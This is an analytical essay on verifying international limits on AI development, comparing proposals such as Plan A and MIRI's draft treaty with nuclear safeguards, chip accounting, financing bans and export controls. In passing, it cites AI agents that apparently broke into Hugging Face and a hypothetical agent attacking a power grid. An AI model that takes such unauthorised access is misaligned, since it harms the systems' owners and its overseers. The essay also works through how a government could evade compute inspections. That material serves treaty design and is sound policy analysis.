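The most detailed recent proposal for a long agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. According to Gan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters, and their research would be open to view.

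A five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Plan A could still work, because Gan's result depends on his monitoring cost and on compute doubling every six months, which may no longer be true in 2035. But the plan needs inspections that get cheaper or faster as the pause goes on, or a limit on new chips. Plan A also stops at a much higher level of capability than Gan's game does. In his model, research near that level is up to ten times as productive with the same compute, so a cheater could probably close a given gap sooner. But by then the countries would have had six years under the agreement to learn how to inspect each other and make such systems safe.

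MIRI wants to stop much earlier. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer.

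The treaty would forbid outright any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. The research restrictions are necessary because better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they do the thresholds in national laws. At the rate of algorithmic progress Epoch AI estimated, four and a half years from now a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁶ today.

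| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where development stops | At the level of top human experts, in 2035 | Below today's frontier, as soon as the treaty is in force |
| What inspectors mainly check | Declared compute, data centres and training runs | Chips in all but the smallest clusters, and training runs above 10²² operations |
| Main difficulty | Keeping a pause stable for five years with very capable AI | Persuading governments to give up capabilities they already have |

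MIRI's earlier limit is safer if it holds, because models at that level are fairly harmless and a cheater would have further to go to build a dangerous one. But it requires governments and companies to give up far more, before most of them think the danger justifies it. Plan A requires less at first, so states are more likely to sign it, but it relies on a pause that begins when a cheater could benefit quickly.

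### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have so far agreed to nothing close to either proposal. American and Chinese officials held their first exchange on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in wording, since the White House now calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing still calls it AI.

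Neither statement limits training, compute or the pace of development. The channel could still reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A channel would at least give Washington a way to explain what happened.

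Under a future agreement, an accused government could use the same channel to answer a false alarm before its rival restarted development. Officials who already knew each other could also respond faster to a true alarm. In Gan's example, each month they save in responding is worth about four more months of cooperation.

First the two governments have to decide what counts as an incident. The policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He adds that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report such events, so that each government learns of them and can warn the other. The United States has a gap here, since it isn't clear that California's law covered the Hugging Face attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a narrower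 channel for incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Chinese negotiators had similar questions in mind for the November round. According to Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two sides could try to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would go beyond a hotline. Bessent's public aims were more modest. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods is a sensible start, since countries that measure capability differently can't agree on where to limit it.

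The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. Trump said on the same trip that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In Gan's game, this would be a promise without monitoring, so each side will keep it only as long as it wants to anyway.

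The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. It is unclear whether the officials met that day or what they agreed. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

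## How nuclear treaties were verified and what carries over to AI

Gan calculates how often inspectors would have to find evidence of cheating, but leaves open how they would find it. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for more than fifty years. They check civilian power plants and military bases to try to discover cheating while other countries can still respond. They must also avoid learning too many of their hosts' secrets.

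### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and commits all its other members never to acquire them. The other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, such as generating electricity. The IAEA calls these checks *safeguards*. They focus on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

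Each country declares its nuclear facilities and keeps an account of the material in each. Inspectors visit and check the account by counting and weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched the stored material, so inspectors don't have to measure it all again.

How thorough inspections must be depends on how much material a bomb needs and how quickly a country could build one. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly enough for one weapon, for example 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon a country could turn the material into a weapon. Critics consider both standards too loose. They say a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much material, and that modern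 equipment enriches uranium faster than the IAEA assumes when it schedules inspections.

For the most sensitive material, the IAEA wants at least a 90 percent chance of noticing that some is missing, and it can achieve this without measuring everything. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, and the government secretly empties eight of them. Inspectors who check 50 containers at random have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty one. If the government instead takes 40 grams from every container, inspectors can detect the loss by measuring any one of them, but only with a precise enough instrument. The IAEA therefore makes quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few.

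### What the safeguards caught and missed

As of early 2023, no country was publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it was a non-nuclear member of the treaty, or to have taken a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. Baker cites a count of seven members that did pursue a bomb: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia.

Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built undeclared nuclear facilities that the original safeguards failed to reveal. Those safeguards covered only declared facilities, partly because the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any others and thought few countries could build them. Iraq proved them wrong by coming close to making a bomb, doing some of the work in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The IAEA learned this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

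The IAEA then negotiated the *Additional Protocol*, an extra agreement that over half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have adopted. It allows inspectors to visit almost any location in a country, usually on 24 hours' notice, and to wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect particles of nuclear material. Inspectors found unexplained uranium this way at three undeclared sites in Iran. But Baker knows of no other country that pursued a weapon while applying the protocol, so the stronger system has been tested only once.

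Inspectors rarely find secret sites on their own. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

Detecting a violation doesn't stop it. In the early 1990s, the IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. The inspectors could only report the violation to the United Nations, and other governments had to decide what to do about it. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

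### How the superpowers counted each other's missiles

The first limits on American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. On-site inspections came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles in total. Each also stationed about 30 monitors outside a missile plant in the other. Without entering the plant, the monitors checked every object leaving it that was big enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary.

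Some checks needed new equipment. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Experts developed a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

START I extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers in 1991, and New START followed in 2010. Each country gave the other a list of its weapons, with their types and locations, and kept it up to date. The other country checked the list with satellites and on-site inspections. INF and the two START treaties set yearly quotas of 10 to 28 inspections.

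Baker points out that a detailed list makes lying harder. If Russia had declared only a total, the United States would have needed to know about many Russian bases to disprove that number. With a figure for every base, a visit to one base could be enough to reveal a false declaration. New START also banned tricks such as jamming satellites or hiding mobile missiles under nets.

New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile directly. The hosts opened the missile's front end but put a soft cover over the warheads to hide how they worked. The treaty dropped the permanent monitoring of missile plants, which had reportedly been expensive and not very useful.

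Neither country seems to have kept far more weapons than these treaties allowed. The one serious accusation of secret cheating concerned the INF Treaty. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia had begun developing about five years earlier. Russia apparently needed two more years to finish the tests. By about 2019, it had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number the Soviet Union had before the treaty.

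Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough, since the United States probably found out before the missile gave Russia much of an advantage. The United States still left the treaty in 2019. A five-year delay would be far too long for AI, since a cheater in Gan's scenario needs at most a year.

New START's inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. For the first time in decades, the world's two largest nuclear arsenals have no formal monitoring.

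### The decline of verified agreements

New START was one of the last arms control treaties with independent verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40 percent have no oversight at all. Countries concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

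The analysis came out of a two-day workshop, and it counts new agreements, not inspections. The IAEA still carried out about 2,900 inspections in both 2019 and 2020, under agreements that mostly date from earlier decades. So inspectors still have the skills, but governments have made few new promises to admit them. Wan and colleagues think governments make such promises only when they trust each other and both sides feel very vulnerable, as they did late in the Cold War.

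In *Trust but Quantify*, from the same workshop, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I got 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention got 19. The team chose the weights itself, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the nuclear treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention is large. The team attributes it to politics rather than to how dangerous the weapons are. The United States and the Soviet Union were equally able to demand strict inspections of each other, whereas agreements among many countries tend to have weaker ones. An AI agreement between the United States and China would also benefit from involving only two countries, but the United States may see less reason to open its data centres while it is ahead.

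### Declaring and counting chips

Advanced chips are the closest thing to uranium in AI because they are scarce, hard to make and necessary for training a frontier model. Baker sketches how inspectors could account for them. Each country would declare where its AI chips are, and every chip would have a unique identifier, such as a serial number. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, ask the data centre to produce those chips and check that nobody had tampered with them. They would also search the building for undeclared chips, compare its layout with the declared floor plan and leave cameras behind.

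Scher and Thiergart of MIRI think countries could start counting chips immediately if they gave inspectors access (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Later, chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each answer took would show the maximum distance between the chip and that server. This would make some inspections unnecessary and reveal only each chip's approximate location. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

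To account for new chips, monitors could watch the exits of chip factories, as the INF monitors did at missile plants. They could also compare a factory's purchases of materials with the output it declares. This should be easier than tracking uranium because so few companies can make advanced chips. Existing chips are harder to account for because a country could leave some of them off its first declaration, and smuggling has made sales records less reliable.

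The cost of inspecting AI chips seems manageable. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, roughly 0.02 percent of what the four largest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. Baker's rough estimates for AI chip inspections range from less than the cost of nuclear inspections to ten times as much. He assumed 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, and the number has surely grown since. Even so, an inspectorate ten times the size of the IAEA's would cost very little compared with the data centres.

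### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips shows where they are but not how they are being used, and nuclear treaties offer little help with checking their use. A missile inspector only had to decide whether a missile was of a banned type, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models can't yet offer evidence that all experts would accept.

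Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that a country has to prove:

- It produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it says.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules.
- Its declared work accounts for all the computing in its known data centres.
- It has no hidden data centres or large hidden stocks of chips.

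A cheater will falsify whichever claim the inspectors are worst at checking. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Some exist for ordinary cybersecurity, but they need to withstand attacks by governments |
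| Network taps | A device copies the data that passes between chips and compares it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and have a reason to do so | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now |
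| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Already exists |

The sensors would support a method called *compute accounting*. A data centre keeps a log of its jobs, and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs on separate computers that both countries trust. These computers would have to be built first. If the results match, the log is probably accurate. The inspectors then add up the chip time that the verified jobs needed and check that too little is left over for a forbidden training run. A cheater might overstate how long its permitted jobs took and use the difference for secret training, so inspectors would also need good estimates of how long each job should take.

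Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler check that doesn't require access to anyone's code. A data centre could connect its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups would have to exchange to train one model together. The check would probably need only small changes to existing equipment, but better methods of training across slow links would make it less effective.

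A 2024 report describes a sealed processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the work the data centre has declared. The report estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods in the report need years of research.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but nobody has tested most of these answers against a government that wants to cheat. They expect that cheaters could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement that took effect soon would therefore depend mainly on declarations, counting, cameras and people.

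Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read a data centre's code has less need to guess what it is running from its power use. But Coe and Vaynman warn about this kind of access.

### Staff, spies and surprise visits

A large secret training programme needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might talk. If 50 people know about it and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does. These numbers are illustrative, and the chances wouldn't be independent in practice. A government could choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues therefore rate whistleblower programmes as ready to use but of unclear effectiveness.

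The IAEA's record suggests tips would matter most for finding hidden data centres. But inspectors need the right to visit the suspected site if other countries are to believe a tip. Nuclear safeguards lacked an effective right of this kind until the Additional Protocol, but an AI agreement could include one from the start.

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI treaty would have less evidence to find than nuclear inspectors do. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter particles that can show what happened in a building even after the equipment is gone. Nuclear tests send out shock waves, and a worldwide network of sensors, with 300 stations planned, detected all six North Korean tests. A training run leaves no comparable trace. Once a government has removed the chips, inspectors might find only an empty hall with an unusually large power supply.

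### A hidden training run

Suppose a country wants to hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. A run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, then needs

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

If better algorithms triple efficiency each year, slightly faster than Epoch AI's past estimate, the same capability needs about 10,700 chips after one year and 3,600 after two. The table shows how this changes the inspectors' task. It assumes that the country has declared a million chips, with 100,000 of them in one declared data centre, and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

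| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for the run | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| Random checks for a 90 percent chance of noticing that this many declared chips are missing | About 70 | About 215 | About 640 |
| Share of the computing in the large data centre that inspectors must verify to rule out the run | 68% | 89% | 96% |
| Power needed at a secret site | 45 megawatts | 15 megawatts | 5 megawatts |

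Inspectors can easily do enough checks if the cheater takes chips from its declared stock, because even 640 is few for a country with a million chips. They would need to visit often, though, because an inspector who comes every three months could arrive just after the run has finished. The IAEA's monthly visits are a better model.

Compute accounting gets harder much faster. Verifying 68 percent of a data centre's work leaves room for errors and confidential jobs, but verifying 96 percent leaves hardly any. Random checks also cannot find chips that the country never declared. Inspectors who compare declarations with sales records can tolerate a gap of up to 3.2 percent of a million chips at first, but only 0.36 percent after two years. By then, the secret site needs so little power that it would look like many ordinary industrial sites.

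After three years, the run needs only about 1,200 chips. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and suggest that inspectors might set the limit as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. A limit that high would make inspections cheaper and less intrusive, but it would miss the run in this example even today. MIRI's draft treaty is safer in this respect because it covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the same rate of progress, it would take about seven years for the 90-day run to fit on 16 chips.

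A cheater could also halve the number of chips by training for twice as long, or use fewer, newer chips. But the cheater would have to hide experiments as well as the final training run. A treaty that restricted AI research might also slow improvements in algorithms. And if the parties stopped at a frontier well above 10²⁶ operations, a country trying to overtake it would need a much larger run, which would be easier to find.

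### How far the comparison holds

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already overcome. Countries would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system they could later expand. To reach this conclusion, he lists the objections governments raised to nuclear inspections and asks whether each would be worse for AI. This method works well for familiar objections, such as cost and espionage, but it can miss problems that nuclear inspectors never had.

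One of these problems is that a government can copy a model without anything going missing. If it takes plutonium out of a store, the account comes up short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it ends, because finding out after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

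Verification is also difficult because most uses of AI chips are civilian. Daley cites Vaynman and Volpe, who compare missiles in silos with biotechnology. A missile is easy to recognise and is separate from civilian industry, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. This helps explain why missile treaties have much stronger verification than the Biological Weapons Convention, although disputes over trade secrets and export controls also held the convention back. AI falls between the two, because a large data centre is easy to see but may serve customers, researchers and the army.

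Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and may give less weight to national interests. The IAEA already inspects private nuclear power companies, because their governments require them to cooperate, so private ownership alone doesn't rule out inspections. Trade secrets are a bigger worry. Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules when countries negotiated the IAEA's safeguards, and an AI company has more to lose, since a thief could carry away its best model on a few storage drives.

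Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" methods to AI, which they see as a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons. One model might do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins on the same day, with no change to an inspector's inventory. They think inspections and ceilings don't suit computing time, trained models or engineering talent.

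The superpowers accepted limits on nuclear weapons partly because each knew that the other could still destroy it. An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such reason for restraint. Daley replies to this kind of objection by calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control still provides ways to work out what inspectors can observe, which secrets they would learn and how much doubt a government should accept.

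Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting chips can't control what people do with a finished model. But they go too far in dismissing inspections of computing, because no government could enforce the chip and cloud controls they favour without knowing who has the chips and who is using them. In reply, Daley successfully defends the verification methods but concedes that the history of arms control gives little reason to expect a leader in AI to want an agreement.

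Partly for this reason, Daley considers a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither would have to stop, and each would get some warning of the other's progress. That warning could be worth having if neither expects a small lead to last, but a country that expects to win outright would still refuse.

Even this bargain could fail, because better monitoring also exposes more secrets. Records of chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, and future AI systems might extract more from the same records. A country that fears this will share less, which makes its rival more doubtful and more likely to demand access. Daley wants monitoring that reveals whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, much as the soft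 cover did for New START's warheads. Nobody has shown that this would work for data centres against a determined government.

Better instruments won't settle how much doubt is acceptable, either. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed inspections most. Similarly, opponents of an AI agreement could always describe a smaller hidden training run that inspectors might miss, and their examples would become more convincing as algorithms improve.

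Countries can start testing ways to verify limits on AI before they agree on the limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and governments at the time would have considered today's short-notice inspections an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty. Methods for AI can't take decades to develop, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. For example, the United States and China could each let inspectors count the chips in one commercial data centre.

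## What chemical, ozone, export and weapons-finance controls show

Nuclear treaties mostly limit weapons that governments own. An AI agreement would also have to cover private companies, their suppliers and their investors. Governments have tried to do this with other dangerous goods by banning banks from financing certain weapons, refusing to export sensitive equipment, inspecting private chemical plants and phasing out the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

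### Bans on financing cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Many of them fail to explode and can kill people years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons. It has 112 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined.

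Twelve members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have laws against investing in cluster munitions (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). The Dutch peace group PAX (2018) listed another 35 countries that interpret the treaty's ban on assisting production to cover investment. A financing ban could make capital harder to get or embarrass a company into giving up a small, unpopular product.

PAX's *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions* names six manufacturers that stopped between 2009 and 2018. The best evidence that investors can end production comes from Singapore Technologies Engineering, Singapore's only manufacturer of cluster munitions, which announced in 2015 that it would no longer make them. Its president wrote that this was partly because investors often asked about the weapons, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor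 2025*. Singapore now says it has no active production.

Textron, the last American manufacturer, gave different reasons a year later. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) reports that the company cited "reduced orders" and trouble getting government approval for sales. The US military had budgeted nothing for new cluster munitions since 2007, and the Obama administration had just suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia. Textron was losing customers, so it might have stopped production even if every bank had been willing to lend to it.

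In Israel, pressure from investors changed which company made a cluster shell but didn't end production. Elbit Systems cancelled the shell, called the M999, after a backlash from investors in countries that had joined the convention, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). But Israel had set up a state-owned arms company, Tomer, that wasn't limited by such pressure. In September 2025, the US Department of Defense agreed to pay Tomer $210 million over three years for a renamed version of the shell. The US Army has also asked for bids from companies that can make at least 30,000 a year, aiming to produce them in the United States, according to Truthout's *Human Rights Groups Call on Congress to Stop Purchase*.

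Something similar seems to have happened in South Korea. Hanwha moved its cluster munitions business into a new company with its own development and production capabilities (Hwang, *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector*). It then sold 78 percent of that company for 7.8 billion won to a firm set up mainly by the employees (Park, *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)*). Hanwha reportedly did this because the weapons were hurting its sales abroad (The Asia Business Daily, *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management*). South Korea's defence ministry later confirmed that a contractor it didn't name had made cluster munitions in 2024.

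Total investment in listed producers can fall even when shareholders keep their stock, because the list itself changes. PAX's *Worldwide Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2018) reported that investment in the producers on its list had fallen from $31 billion to $9 billion in a year. But two manufacturers had just left the list, so the total no longer included stock that shareholders still held in them. Three of the seven producers on the 2018 list were new.

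The coalition's 2026 report found evidence of new cluster munition production in nine countries, up from four in the 2025 report, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). None of the nine has joined the convention. Seventeen members made cluster munitions before joining, and no member is confirmed to have made them afterward. The ban on production has therefore held well where governments accepted it, though the countries that joined may also have needed the weapons least. Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, left the convention in March 2025.

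### The campaign against nuclear weapons makers

Campaigners have also pressed banks and funds to stop financing the companies that build nuclear weapons. *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026) found 301 financial institutions with significant ties to 25 such companies, up from 260 in the previous count. Investors held $709 billion of the companies' shares and bonds, 38 percent more than a year earlier.

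This increase doesn't prove that investors bought more, because the total also rises with share prices and the list of companies had changed. Loans and underwriting (helping a company sell new shares or bonds) are better evidence because they bring companies money directly. Loans rose by 1 percent and underwriting by 43 percent. Most of these companies also have other businesses, so only part of the money supports nuclear weapons, but there is no sign that the companies are short of capital.

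One company, Jacobs Solutions, left the list after spinning off the business that helps run the US nuclear test site in Nevada. A newly listed company, Amentum, took over the work, and the site kept operating. Muñoz and Snyder don't say that investors caused the spin-off. Governments are the customers for nuclear weapons and spent more than $100 billion on them in 2024, so they can pay a new contractor. In Russia, the manufacturers belong to the state or have no known private investors.

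Investors have also become more willing to fund weapons. In a survey of fund managers by the investment bank Jefferies, 34 percent allowed investment in nuclear weapons and 38 percent prohibited holding their makers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost ‘Nuclear Exposure’* (2026). In November 2025, Norway suspended the rules under which its state pension fund excluded companies, as the Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* explains. Under interim rules, the council is to identify makers of nuclear weapons and cluster munitions only for possible action by the fund as a shareholder.

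### What a financing ban would do to AI

AI developers depend more on private investors than weapons makers do. Governments will buy missiles even if pension funds object, but OpenAI had to lower its fundraising target in 2026 when investors hesitated. A ban on new investment could therefore affect AI more than it has affected weapons, if it covered most of the funding.

A ban by twelve mostly small countries would not do that. Much of the capital for AI is American, and other lenders would replace most of what the twelve withdrew. AI companies would also resist much harder. Hanwha sold its stake at a price that valued its whole cluster munitions business at 10 billion won, less than $10 million, so giving it up cost very little. Nvidia can't drop AI chips to protect its reputation, because they are most of what it sells. If private funding did stop, a government that considered AI vital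 to its security could take over the funding, much as Israel did with the M999.

### CoCom and the limits of a shared list

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which had 17 members by the end. The members agreed on separate lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Any member could block an addition to the lists or an exception for a particular sale. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each country enforced the lists through its own laws, and some did so more strictly than others. The European members and Japan generally wanted shorter lists than the United States did, since they had more trade to lose.

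Nobody knows how long CoCom delayed the Soviet Union, because that depends on how fast Soviet industry would have advanced with free access to Western goods. Computers give a rough idea of how far behind it was. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964. Soviet planners decided later that decade to copy it, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, seven or eight years after IBM's announcement, when IBM was already selling the successor. Some of that lag came from the weaknesses of Soviet industry, not from export controls. Copying also kept the Soviet Union behind, like the follower in Gan's model that learns mostly from the leader.

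In the most famous leak, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making submarine propellers in the early 1980s. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The export papers described the machines as simpler models that the rules allowed. CoCom learned of the sale from a former employee of a trading company involved in it. American officials said the machines made Soviet submarines much quieter, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

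A smuggled lithography machine would be less useful than those milling machines were. ASML's most advanced machines need spare parts and regular service from its engineers, so the company would probably notice a missing one and could stop supporting it. AI chips are much easier to smuggle because they are small, they work without the manufacturer's help, and a buyer can collect them in many small shipments.

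### Nuclear suppliers and the Wassenaar Arrangement

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It keeps a *trigger list* of nuclear goods that members export only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspections. In 1992 it added a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, because Iraq had bought many such goods for its weapons programme.

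The first seven members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals with thousands of nuclear weapons each. Neither wanted more countries to have them. The United States and China could make a similar bargain on AI by agreeing not to sell large numbers of advanced chips to countries that refuse inspections. This would be easier than agreeing to limit each other, but it would do nothing about the race between them.

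Pakistan shows how a determined buyer can get around such a group. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan brought home designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. By most accounts, it could build a bomb by the late 1980s, about 15 years after it began trying. Export controls probably caused some of that delay, but Pakistan was also a poor country with little nuclear industry. Once the designs had spread, ordinary engineering firms could become suppliers. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had parts for Libya made in Malaysia, which wasn't a member of the group.

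The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. The members don't always apply its rules evenly. In 2008 they made an exception that let India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, buy nuclear goods without opening all its facilities to inspectors.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and is weaker. Its members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and tell each other about some sales, but each decides for itself what to license (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Russia is a member and has blocked updates to the lists since it invaded Ukraine. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, so the others have had to adopt new controls outside it.

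| | Governments that have to cooperate | Main ways around the controls |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 17 | False export papers, purchases through neutral countries |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Parts from ordinary engineering firms, factories in non-member countries |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | A member that is willing to license the sale |
| Advanced AI chips | About five: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Smuggled chips, rented computing time, a domestic chip industry |

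The supply of advanced chips depends on ASML, TSMC and three memory makers, and is far more concentrated than the supply of machine tools or centrifuge parts ever was. To restrict chipmaking equipment for China, the United States mainly had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, and did not need a consensus of 42 countries that included Russia.

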